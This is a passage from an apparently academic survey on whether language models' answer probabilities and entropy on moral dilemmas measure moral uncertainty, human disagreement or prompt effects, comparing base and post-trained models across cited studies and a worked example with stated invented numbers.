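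Suitable human data already exist. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced 148 short cases about whether someone may break a rule. Each example printed in the paper has about 60 to 90 human answers. In one set of cases, 5% of people would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skip to the front of the queue, but 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting. In another set, a camp bans jumping into the pool with a big splash. When the ban is meant to protect artwork from the water, 32% would make an exception for a child who is too small to make a loud noise but still splashes.

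Jin and colleagues turned these shares into yes/no labels for scoring models, so the traveller and the small child both count as "no", although the original shares have entropies of 0.27 bits for the traveller and 0.90 bits for the child. Many of the cases share a rule and setting and differ only in a detail, so their wording varies less than that of the two MoralChoice sets. A researcher could score a base model on these cases, average over question forms, and see whether the entropy of its answers rises from the traveller to the child.

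## What calibration means for a moral question, before and after post-training

Suppose a researcher ran that test and a base model gave "no" a probability of 60% for the small child at the pool. To judge that figure, the researcher needs something to compare it with, which could be the correct answer or the share of people who give each answer. A model can match one of these without matching the other.

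### Truth and populations

A model is calibrated to truth if the answers it gives probability $p$ are correct a fraction $p$ of the time. Measuring this requires many questions and an answer key. If a calibrated model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of 100 trivia questions, about 70 of those answers should be right.

A model is calibrated to a population when the probability it gives each answer matches the share of a named group of people who give that answer. Baan and colleagues require this match on every text, so a researcher can check it one question at a time. In *Position* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues call a model that meets this standard "distributionally pluralistic".

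The two standards give the same result in the pedestrian case because nearly everyone agrees on the answer. People don't agree on the mother's case. If there is a moral truth about assisted dying, calibration to truth makes sense in principle, but nobody can measure it without first settling the question. If there is no moral truth about it, calibration to truth doesn't make sense even in principle. Researchers can still test models on cases where people agree, but good results there don't show that the probabilities are right on contested cases.

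A model can still be calibrated to a population, as long as the researcher chooses the population. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no obvious target population, and that for many open-ended questions nobody has data on how people answer. This kind of calibration also matches people's opinions whether or not they are right, so a model calibrated to a slaveholding society would often answer that slavery is permissible.

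Baan and colleagues showed that a model whose probabilities exactly match human vote shares can score badly on calibration to truth. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give an example of the reverse, in which annotators split 60/40 on a text. A model that gives the majority answer 100% has no calibration error if the majority counts as correct, but its probabilities show none of the disagreement. A model can also be calibrated to truth without any information about individual questions. If "yes" is the correct answer to half the questions in a set, a model that gives "yes" 50% every time is perfectly calibrated.

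### Why training rewards matching frequencies

In pretraining, a model's loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Consider all the places in the training text where a certain context occurs. Suppose a share $q$ of them continue with "wrong" and the rest with "fine". If the model gives "wrong" a probability of $p$, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p).$$

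The derivative is

$$L'(p) = -\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

which is negative when $p$ is below $q$, zero when they are equal, and positive when $p$ is above $q$. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability equals the frequency in the text. If 70% of the continuations are "wrong", a model that gives "wrong" 70% has an average loss of 0.88 bits. An even split costs 1 bit. Giving "wrong" 95% costs 1.35 bits, because the model pays 4.3 bits whenever the text continues with "fine".

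The same holds for any number of continuations. If $q_y$ is the frequency of continuation $y$ and $p_y$ is the model's probability for it, then

$$-\sum_y q_y \log p_y = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The entropy $H(q)$ is how unpredictable the text itself is, given that context.

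An ideal base model would therefore give each answer a probability equal to how often it follows the prompt in text. This frequency needn't match what is right, since writers can be wrong. It also needn't match public opinion, because people who write more count for more. Suppose 20 people in a town of 100 think assisted dying is wrong and write four posts each, while the other 80 think it is fine and write 40 posts in total. An ideal model trained on these 120 posts would give "wrong" a probability of 67%, although only 20% of the town holds that view.

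Sorensen and colleagues use a similar argument to suggest that pretraining helps a model reflect the population of internet users. They add that repeated training on the same text complicates the argument, as do clues to the answer within the text. Real base models also fall short of the ideal because most prompts never appear in the training text, so the model has to generalise from others. This may partly explain why base models gave near-even answers to census questions on which people largely agree.

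### A mixture of speakers

An ideal base model can split its probability evenly between two answers even when no writer is unsure. Suppose half the documents that begin with the mother's case come from a religious forum, where the next word is "wrong" 95% of the time, and half come from a campaigners' forum, where it is "wrong" 5% of the time. These are the probabilities in the bottom row of the first section's table. If the prompt doesn't show which forum it comes from, the model's best prediction is an even split. That split has 1 bit of entropy, and 0.71 bits of it come from the missing information about the forum. The other 0.29 bits may not come from anyone's hesitation either, because one in 20 members of each forum could firmly disagree with the rest.

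Now suppose the prompt contains a phrase that is four times as common on the religious forum. The probability that the writer belongs to that forum rises to 80%, the probability of "wrong" rises to 77%, and the entropy falls to 0.78 bits. The phrase only gave a clue about the writer, but a researcher might conclude that it made the case easier.

Some evidence suggests that base models' answers vary with the speaker roughly as people's do. In their study of economic opinions, Grief-Albert and colleagues had the interviewee first identify with one of six groups, such as Republicans, Protestants or people with high incomes, and then measured how much the answers differed between each pair of groups. Pairs that differed more among people also tended to differ more in the three base models, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, but the differences were about 70% as large as among people. In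 the post-trained versions, the correlations were 0.35 to 0.59 and the differences were about twice as large as among people.

This makes it more plausible that a base model's answer to an unattributed question is an average over such groups, but doesn't prove it. Whether any of these speakers' views could count as the model's own is a separate question.

### Base models on factual questions

The frequency argument applies to single tokens. Because the same answer can be worded in many ways, a model could be calibrated on every token without being calibrated on the meaning of its answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are calibrated on meaning, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. They tested base and post-trained models from several families, with about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

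For each question, the researchers gave the model five worked examples and sampled 50 answers. They grouped answers with the same meaning, using another language model where simple text matching wasn't enough. The share of samples in the largest group was the model's confidence in that meaning. This confidence was calibrated to truth if it matched how often the largest group was correct. For example, the group should be correct on about 70% of the questions where it held 70% of the samples.

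Nearly all the base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a short phrase or a full sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A less accurate model can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with the same loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but only 60% accurate. It could reduce its loss by about 0.03 bits per question by lowering the probability of every phrasing of its top answer so that they total 60%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They then assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds such improvements when they are easy to learn.

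An improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict the meaning of its answer before it starts writing. To test this, researchers trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the models' distribution over answers directly from the question. Calibration was better where these predictions were more accurate.

This also explains why base models became poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering maths problems. The outcome of a long calculation is hard to predict at the start. The models became underconfident. Their most common answer to a school maths problem was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples.

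### Why this does not carry over to moral questions

The theory predicts that the model's probabilities match how often each completion occurs in its training text. On trivia, the completion in the text is usually the correct answer, so probabilities that match the text also match the truth. After a moral question, the completion is whatever verdict the writer gave. If the theory also applies to moral questions, then on those where a base model assigns its leading verdict a probability of 70%, writers should give that verdict about 70% of the time.

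Inferring moral truth from these probabilities also requires assuming that writers are right as often as the model predicts they will agree, while inferring public opinion requires assuming that the writers represent the public. The trivia results support neither assumption. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the result to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the correct answers don't follow the pattern of the training text. A widespread moral error would cause the same problem, but there would be no answer key to check against.

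Even if a model's probabilities matched the writers' answers, they would match only on average over a set of questions. Suppose writers split 90/10 on half of a set of moral questions and 50/50 on the other half, and a model gives its leading verdict 70% on all of them. Writers give that verdict 70% of the time on average, so the model is calibrated. But its entropy is 0.88 bits on every question, contested or clear, so it fails the test of whether entropy rises with disagreement. Nakkiran and colleagues studied only this average kind of calibration, and consider calibration of the whole answer distribution too demanding to expect in general.

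### What post-training rewards

Preference training rewards a model for giving the preferred answer rather than for matching how often annotators prefer each one. Suppose annotators prefer a reply that says "wrong" 60% of the time and one that says "fine" 40% of the time. A model that answers in those proportions gives the preferred reply $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, while one that always answers "wrong" gives it 60% of the time. If training rewards only this rate, the best policy is never to answer "fine". Developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, so real training may not remove the minority answer completely.

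Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies, still uses the log loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and the fine-tuned version were both better calibrated than the version that also had DPO. Most of the miscalibrated post-trained models in their larger comparison were overconfident.

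But supervised fine-tuning can also reduce the variety of answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far models' repeated answers were from target proportions. For OLMo-2, the total variation distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The base models weren't reliable either. All three that the paper compared with instruction-tuned versions failed both five-option targets.

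The supervised results don't necessarily conflict. Log loss rewards matching the proportions in the example replies. If those examples include one careful answer to each question, the model learns to answer with less variety than the public would.

### Higher entropy and the match with public opinion

In an early study, Sorensen and colleagues compared base and post-trained models with human answers. They used 741 questions from international opinion surveys, including whether divorce is morally acceptable, and 120 questions about personality. They read the probabilities of the answer letters and averaged them over five prompts. The base models were closer to the human answers in nearly every comparison. The one exception was GPT-3 on the personality questions, and they weren't sure that the version they used was a base model.

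The base models' answers were also more evenly spread. On the opinion questions, their average entropy was 1.19 to 1.40, compared with 0.99 for Americans and 0.51 to 1.15 for the post-trained models. The base models might therefore have been closer just because they put less probability on wrong answers, without being any better at identifying the popular ones.

To check this, Sorensen and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's probabilities among the answer options. Shuffling keeps the entropy the same but removes any connection between an answer's probability and its content. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance from Americans' answers before and after shuffling. A lower distance means a closer match.

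| Base model and post-trained version | Base | Post-trained | Base, shuffled | Post-trained, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA and Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B and Chat | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B and Chat | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B and Instruct | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

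Shuffling moved every model further from the human answers, so entropy alone doesn't explain any model's match with them. But in all six pairs, the base model was still closer to the human answers than its post-trained version, by at least as much as before shuffling. The difference in entropy is therefore enough to produce the whole gap. Sorensen and colleagues conclude more cautiously that entropy explains part of the similarity and that something else may contribute.

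The control doesn't show that the post-trained models had better information about public opinion either. Shuffling can worsen the match with people more for a model that puts most of its probability on one popular answer than for a model with a nearly even spread. On the personality questions, shuffling left the Llama 2 13B base model's distance unchanged at 0.42, so its match with people there came entirely from its spread.

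Grief-Albert and colleagues' results are better evidence that base models have information about opinions. Their newer base models reproduced differences between Republicans and Protestants fairly well, which an even split can't do. But neither study measured how well base models match people on moral dilemmas.

### Confidence before and after instruction tuning

More recent studies confirm that post-training concentrates answer probabilities, and show that it has other effects too. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The paper notes that a model's most likely answer would stay the same if post-training only made the model more deterministic.

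In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on science, general knowledge and commonsense questions. The table shows their results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Entropy is given as a share of its maximum, and the last column shows the expected calibration error of the answer probabilities in percentage points.

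| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Entropy, base → tuned | Calibration error, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.43 → 0.13 | 4.4 → 21.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.68 → 0.33 | 1.2 → 22.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% → 68.4% | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.5 → 5.9 |

Qwen became far more certain without becoming more accurate. Entropy also fell and calibration got worse for all three models on the other two question sets. Instruction tuning sometimes changed which answer a model considered most probable. Mistral's accuracy on the commonsense questions rose from 57% to 69%, while Qwen's fell from 85% to 83%. So when a post-trained model is more certain about a moral dilemma than its base version, tuning may have made it more confident in the same answer or changed its answer.

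Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 30 base and instruction-tuned models with the probabilities they gave to their answers. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135. In many instruction-tuned models, the answer probabilities bunched near 1, which left little variation for stated confidence to match.

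The two studies differ on whether tuning makes stated confidence more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found an average calibration error of 0.29 for instruction-tuned models and 0.19 for base models. Proskurina and colleagues found that the error was lower after tuning in six of nine comparisons, partly because some base models' stated confidence was very low on questions they mostly got right. The effect probably depends on the model, the task and the prompt.

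Post-training doesn't always worsen calibration. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that the standard instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than the base models in all 10 comparisons. But the paper's own post-training method, designed to preserve a range of answers, gave the best calibration in 9 of 15 comparisons.

These comparisons also depend on the prompt format. A base model has no chat format, so plain text is the only format both versions share. Reblitz-Richardson found that plain-text prompts give misleading results for chat models on moral choices, and therefore describes the Olmo 3 base model's result without treating it as a valid comparison with the post-trained version. A researcher who uses each model's natural format instead can't be sure whether a difference comes from the training or from the prompt format.

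### Reasoning models and disagreement

Ni and colleagues examined whether reasoning helps models predict how much people disagree. All their models were post-trained. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which had learned to reason by training on tasks with checkable answers, with models built on the same base models but trained on human preferences. The models estimated what share of annotators would label a text as hateful, say it expressed a given emotion, or prefer one chatbot reply to another.

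On texts where annotators were closely divided, the reasoning models gave better estimates in only 18% of comparisons. But in 70% of comparisons, the preference-trained models did better when they reasoned step by step than when they answered immediately, so reasoning itself is unlikely to be the problem.

Without examples in the prompt, the reasoning models were on average less accurate on all five datasets than preference-trained models that reasoned before answering. They were more accurate on four of the five than preference-trained models that answered immediately. In a sample of texts where DeepSeek-R1 and its preference-trained counterpart gave different estimates, the reasoning model usually reasoned as if all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way. Training on tasks with one correct answer may encourage this, which would be a particular problem for moral dilemmas.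 However, none of the tasks in these datasets required a moral verdict on an action.

In 98% of comparisons on the divided texts, the models' stated estimates of how the annotators split were also closer to the actual split than the proportions in their sampled answers. When sampled, the models were prompted for the most likely human label, so even a model with a perfect estimate of a 60/40 split should have answered with the majority label every time.

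### An even split before post-training and a firm answer after it

Suppose a base model assigns 50% probability to each of the two answers in the mother's case, and its post-trained version assigns 95% to refusing. Writers with firm and opposite views would produce the base model's even split too, so the split doesn't show that the choice is hard. It shows that the public is divided only if the model has accurately learned how often writers give each answer and those writers represent the public.

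The post-trained model's 95% doesn't show that the choice is easy, that people agree on it, or that the model lacks information about disagreement. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the post-trained Qwen3-14B had an average distance of 0.46 from human opinion when it answered as a survey participant, but 0.21 when it directly estimated how people would answer. An even split across the options scored 0.27, so the model's own answers were a worse guide to public opinion than assuming an even split, while its estimates were a better one.

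A model may have low entropy because it consistently presents both sides of a question rather than taking one. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, sampled five free-text replies from Llama 2 models to each of 434 controversial questions. Most of the base model's replies said yes or no. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and its replies to the same question were more consistent. If all five replies present both sides, their entropy is 0. A forced choice between refusing and assisting would hide this, because the chat model would have to pick one even if it usually explained the case for each.

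## Experiments that change one thing at a time

A researcher can look for the cause of an even split by changing one part of the prompt and measuring the entropy again. This section first applies the method to the mother's case, using an imaginary base model and invented numbers.

### One dilemma, step by step

Suppose the prompt lists "I assist in suicide" as option A and "I refuse to assist in suicide" as option B, and the model gives each letter a probability of 50%. The researcher then makes the changes in the table. Where a change has two versions, the last column gives their average entropy, and the next row starts from the second version.

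| Change | Probability of refusing | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap order and labels | 50% and 90%, balanced to 75% | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Replace the answer words | 60% | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Subtract the answer prior | 75% | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Fix the reading | 90% or 60% | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Add a missing fact | 90% or 30% | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Name the speaker | 50% or 10% | 0.88 | 0.73 |

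**Order and labels.** When refusing is option A instead of option B, its probability rises from 50% to 90%. Averaging the log odds over both orders cancels the advantage of being A and gives 75%. The original split was even only because a three-to-one preference for A offset a three-to-one preference for refusing. The remaining 0.81 bits of entropy don't come from a fixed preference for A, but they could still depend on how the options are worded.

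**Answer words.** The researcher replaces the options with "I do what she asks" and "I say no to her". The probability of refusing drops to 60% and the entropy rises, so part of the earlier lean toward refusing came from the phrase "assist in suicide". If the entropy had fallen, the original wording would have made the model's verdict look less firm than it was. If the spread stays about the same across several pairs of wordings, it probably doesn't come from any one pair.

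**Answer prior.** Given only the options and no story, the model makes "I do what she asks" twice as probable as refusing. Correcting for this changes the odds for refusing from 3:2 (60%) to 3:1 (75%). The fall in entropy shows that a general preference for one answer was masking the story's effect. The remaining entropy measures the spread of an adjusted score. The correction can remove too much, because a model may give an option such as "I assist in suicide" a low probability for moral reasons even without a story. The later rows use the same correction.

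**Reading.** Helping the mother could mean giving her a fatal injection or leaving pills within her reach. The model gives refusing a probability of 90% under the first reading and 60% under the second, and the average entropy of the two is 0.09 bits lower than the original's. The researcher needs to test both readings, because the pills version alone has more entropy than the original, which would wrongly suggest that the ambiguity contributed nothing. The spread that remains under each reading comes from something else.

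To test whether a missing fact explains the spread, the researcher adds to the pills version either that doctors can still relieve the mother's pain or that they have tried everything. The probability the model gives to refusing rises to 90% with the first fact and drops to 30% with the second. Average entropy falls, which suggests that part of the original spread came from this missing fact. If both sentences had made refusing more likely, a simpler explanation would be that any mention of doctors has that effect. The remaining spread could come from other missing facts, such as whether the mother is lucid.

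**Speaker.** The researcher attributes the answer to either a hospice chaplain or a campaigner for assisted dying. The model assigns refusing a probability of 50% for the chaplain and 10% for the campaigner, so some of the original entropy came from leaving the speaker unspecified. The chaplain's answer still has one bit of entropy, which may be because chaplains disagree with each other or because the model is predicting a chaplain who is torn.

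**A factual question.** Finally, the researcher writes a story of the same length and complexity, in which the mother needs a prescription and a sign gives the pharmacy's opening hours. The researcher then asks the model whether the pharmacy is open. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 97%, the entropy is 0.19 bits, so length and format alone are unlikely to explain the 0.73 bits left in the dilemma. If the entropy for the factual question were also about 0.7 bits, the model might be bad at using the information in stories like these.

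Arbitrary choices are another useful comparison. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured how evenly models choose among 30 numbers. Several base models were close to even, and Llama 3.2 3B had a total variation distance from uniform of only 0.08. A base model can therefore have high entropy when nothing is at stake.

### What counts as a clarification

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) requires a valid clarification to leave exactly one correct answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film, so naming the film meets both requirements.

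A clarification of a moral question has to fix the meaning or the facts, but it doesn't have to leave only one correct answer. A reader can know exactly what the mother is asking and still not know what to do. A researcher who kept only the clarifications that settled the verdict would exclude the cases where moral difficulty remains.

Tang and colleagues also distinguish a question's ambiguity from the part of that ambiguity that a particular model has enough information to detect. A model that has information about only one of the films may answer confidently, although the question is still ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that even models that label a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it almost always answer it directly when they aren't asked to judge it. So low entropy doesn't show that a text is clear. Neither paper tested moral questions.

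### Why the remaining entropy is not proof of moral uncertainty

The 0.73 bits left at the end of the example could still come from disagreement among chaplains, from missing facts, or from the model having seen too few similar texts to predict what a chaplain would say.

The size of each fall also depends on the order of the steps, because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability more when that probability is near 50%. The falls are therefore not shares of a fixed total.

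The evidence for moral difficulty would be stronger if the researcher repeated the procedure on many cases and asked people how hard they found the same clarified texts. If the remaining entropy were higher on the cases that people found harder, and similar factual questions showed no such pattern, missing facts and poor prediction would be less likely explanations. Making more changes to a single case can't provide this evidence.

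### How far irrelevant text moves the answer

Adding a sentence can change a model's answer even if the sentence has nothing to do with the case. In their distractor study, Shaw and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by preceding the MoralChoice scenarios with short stories, such as one about a quiet Saturday breakfast or one about a foul-smelling drunk at a train station.

On contested scenarios, these stories changed the probability of an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points in four post-trained models. On clear scenarios, the average change was about 5 points or less for three of the models, but 22 to 31 points for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

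These figures give a rough standard for the worked example. Adding the missing fact moved the probability of refusing by 30 points in either direction, more than irrelevant text typically does. Specifying the reading moved it by only 15 points, and an irrelevant sentence might have moved it as much. A researcher should therefore add irrelevant sentences of the same length to the same case and measure their effect.

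Any influence toward one answer changes the probabilities more when they start out nearly equal, as in Huang's experiments. The stories could therefore cause larger shifts on contested scenarios even if they don't interact with moral difficulty.

Irrelevant text can also remove almost all of a model's uncertainty. In another of the study's tests, Gemma 3 4B, a post-trained model, judged everyday conduct as good, acceptable or wrong. Its average probability for "wrong" was 51% without a story and 99.7% after unpleasant, unrelated stories. After those stories, the entropy must have been close to zero on nearly every item. A fall in entropy is therefore weak evidence that an added sentence resolved an ambiguity, unless irrelevant sentences don't cause a similar fall.

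Shaw and colleagues also tested three small base models, but only on the clear scenarios. Without a story, these models gave the moral action an average probability of 65% to 73%, compared with 96% to 98% for their post-trained versions. The stories changed the base models' probabilities by 5 to 9 percentage points on average, which is less than the change for post-trained Llama but more than for post-trained Gemma and Qwen.

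A base model that gave the moral action 70% in every clear scenario would have an entropy of 0.88 bits on those scenarios, so its entropy could rise only slightly on contested ones. But the researchers averaged over both orders of the options, so a preference for one answer letter could explain much of the apparent uncertainty.

### Everyday dilemmas in altered versions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) report the largest experiment of this kind on moral dilemmas in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a language model write nearly 30,000 altered versions. Four post-trained models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) then chose among five verdicts, including that the narrator was at fault and that nobody was.

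| Change | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove a sentence, or add or change a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Add a persuasive line, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Retell the story without the forum's language | 24.3% |
| Move the instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Ask for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Give only the dilemma, with no instructions | 55.0% |

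The last three rows come from 100 unaltered dilemmas. The 55% partly reflects measurement error, because another model sorted the free-form advice into the five verdicts, and two people doing the same task agreed on only 66% of replies.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider the effect of trivial edits to be mostly within the models' ordinary inconsistency. When a model judged the same text three times, its verdicts differed in 8.3% of cases. But the researchers counted a change only when one new verdict differed from the most common of the three, which happens less often than a disagreement among three verdicts. If each dilemma has two plausible verdicts, they should expect to count a change without any edit at between a third and two thirds of the 8.3% rate, or in about 3% to 5.5% of cases. Trivial edits therefore probably had a small effect of their own.

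The retold versions changed more than one thing at a time. One kind moved the story into the third person and changed 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the first person but replaced the forum's language with a plain question, "Am I at fault?", and still changed 21.3%. The evaluation prompt also varied with the format. Much of the effect may therefore come from the forum's vocabulary or the prompt rather than the point of view. Forum language could matter even more in a base model, because it helps identify who is likely to reply.

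### Does the correlation show difficulty or instability?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled 15 verdicts per model on each of 200 randomly chosen dilemmas from this set. They used one verdict as the baseline for counting changes and calculated entropy from the other 14. Verdicts changed more often under the edits on dilemmas with higher entropy, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. Entropy therefore accounted for about 5% to 24% of the variance in how often verdicts changed. The abstract gives a higher range of correlations, 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower figures come from the analysis that uses different verdicts for the baseline and the entropy.

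Higher entropy would correlate with apparent fragility even if the edits did nothing, because a model with higher entropy gives more varied answers. If a model gives one verdict 95% of the time and another 5%, two independent answers will differ 9.5% of the time. If the split is 70/30, they will differ 42% of the time.

Some of the instability seems to come from the dilemmas themselves. The researchers also looked at the written reasoning of three post-trained reasoning models. Only 46% of all the reasoning texts contained a recheck of the conclusion, but when one model rechecked its conclusion on a dilemma, the others did too 85% of the time. Models also agreed much less on the dilemmas with the most rechecking. This pattern is hard to explain if each model is unstable for its own reasons, but it could come from badly written posts just as well as from hard choices.

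The difference in how often each type of verdict changed is weaker evidence of moral ambiguity. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this as a sign of real moral ambiguity, but blaming the other person was also the most common verdict, at 56% of the total. If some verdicts are random errors, a rare verdict is more likely to be an error, and a repeat will tend to produce the common verdict instead.

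The correlation is better evidence of instability than of moral difficulty. It fits the idea that hard dilemmas leave models nearly tied between answers, but unclear text and random variation would also produce it. A better test would subtract the changes that occur without edits, then check whether entropy still rises with human disagreement or with how hard people find the dilemma. The results also come only from post-trained models, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that the results may not apply to base models.

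### Asking for the share of people

A researcher can ask a model what share of people would choose each option, as Ni and colleagues did, instead of inferring disagreement from the model's own answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the two approaches in post-trained models, using opinion surveys and ratings of books. The shares the models stated had an average total variation distance of 0.23 to 0.29 from the human answers. The distance for answer probabilities, which were measured in three models, was 0.46 to 0.55. An even split between the options would have been closer, at 0.36.

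Evening out GPT-4's answer probabilities with temperature scaling reduced its distance from 0.55 to 0.27, so the probabilities did contain information about which answers were popular but were far too concentrated. The same correction helped Llama 3 70B Instruct very little.

Later work found similar gaps. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that GPT-4o, when told to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, chose A in all 200 attempts but described the proportions correctly when asked. The gap depends on training. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found stated distributions more accurate than sampled ones for most general-purpose models, but usually not for models trained on human behaviour. One of those, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled distributions and last on stated ones.

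In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on moral judgments. They had 727 Americans rate the morality of 144 short scenarios on a nine-point scale, and compared the ratings with those of four post-trained models. GPT-5's repeated ratings had an average distance of 0.54 from the human distribution, compared with 0.27 for its stated shares. Stated shares worked less well for some other models, such as Qwen3 32B, which gave usable shares for only 81 scenarios, with a distance of 0.55.

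The comparison on these scenarios is unequal because the repeated prompt asked for the model's own rating, not a typical person's. But Dillion and colleagues also used 36 questions from an international survey on family values, and for those the repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. GPT-4.1's distance was still 0.52 when it was sampled repeatedly, compared with 0.13 when it stated the shares itself.

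A model that can accurately estimate what share of people would choose each answer has information about disagreement, but its answer entropy may not reflect it. Suppose a model puts all its probability on "60%" when asked how many people would refuse to help the mother, and all its probability on "refuse" when asked for its own answer. Both answers have zero entropy, although the first describes disagreement. Even an estimate of 50% isn't evidence of moral uncertainty, because a model that gives it could still return the same verdict every time.

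Asking a model directly can also help separate disagreement from unclear text. Dillion and colleagues had the GPT models predict how confusing people would find each scenario and, separately, how much their moral ratings would vary. GPT-5's predictions correlated at 0.81 with people's confusion and at 0.53 with the standard deviation of their ratings. The confusion test was probably easier because it included 60 scenarios from another study, some of them nonsensical, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. People's confusion and the variation in their ratings are different things to predict, since the two correlated at only 0.38.

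### What works with a base model

A researcher can use every step of the worked example with a base model, because each step only changes the text before the answer. Naming a speaker is especially natural, since documents often say who wrote them. Putting the explanation before the verdict is harder, because a base model may never reach a verdict.

A base model may not follow an instruction to state population shares, but it can continue a survey report that begins "Of 100 people asked, the number who would refuse was". Suppose it gives 60 and 70 a probability of 50% each. Its average estimate is then 65, and the entropy of 1 bit measures uncertainty about the survey result, not disagreement among the people surveyed. The researcher would also have to check whether the model gives round numbers too much probability.

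*SimBench* (2025) uses answer probabilities for base models and stated shares for instruction-tuned ones, because stated shares were more accurate for every tuned model in its comparison. As with prompt formats, a difference between the two kinds of model could come from the measurement method as well as the training.

Few-shot examples, solved examples placed before the question, can help with both methods. They show a base model where the answer goes and what form it should take. Examples of how people answered similar questions also give information about the population. Meister and colleagues gave models a group's answers to the five most similar survey questions, which improved the match with the group for all but one of the post-trained models they tested.

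The examples can also create the result. Suppose a base model would split evenly on the mother's case, but three of the four example dilemmas end in a refusal. If the model copies that proportion, it gives refusing 75%, and the examples alone have lowered its entropy from 1 bit to 0.81 bits. Balancing the verdicts and letters reduces this problem, but four firm answers may still suggest that the writer is always sure. Factual examples don't suggest a moral verdict, but they may suggest that every question has one right answer. To measure how much of the spread depends on the choice of examples, the researcher can repeat the test with several sets of examples and treat the set as $Z$ in the entropy identity.

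## Whether answer likelihoods show what a model believes about morality

Suppose a researcher has balanced the options, fixed the reading and supplied the missing facts, and a base model still gives each answer 50% in the mother's case. To conclude that the model is morally uncertain, the researcher needs four premises:

1. The probability responds to what the answer means.
2. It is stable across questions that mean the same thing.
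3. It expresses the model's own attitude and not that of a speaker the model is imitating.
4. Its size is a credence, so a 50/50 split is moral uncertainty.

Experiments can largely settle whether an answer's probability responds to meaning and stays stable. Whether it expresses a belief also depends on what counts as a belief, which philosophers dispute.

### Whether the probability responds to meaning

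The best evidence comes from changing a word or two in a phrase and keeping the rest the same. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote pairs of phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". They followed each phrase with "is morally" or just "is". A model's score was the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus the total for 14 disapproving ones. They tested seven base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version of each.

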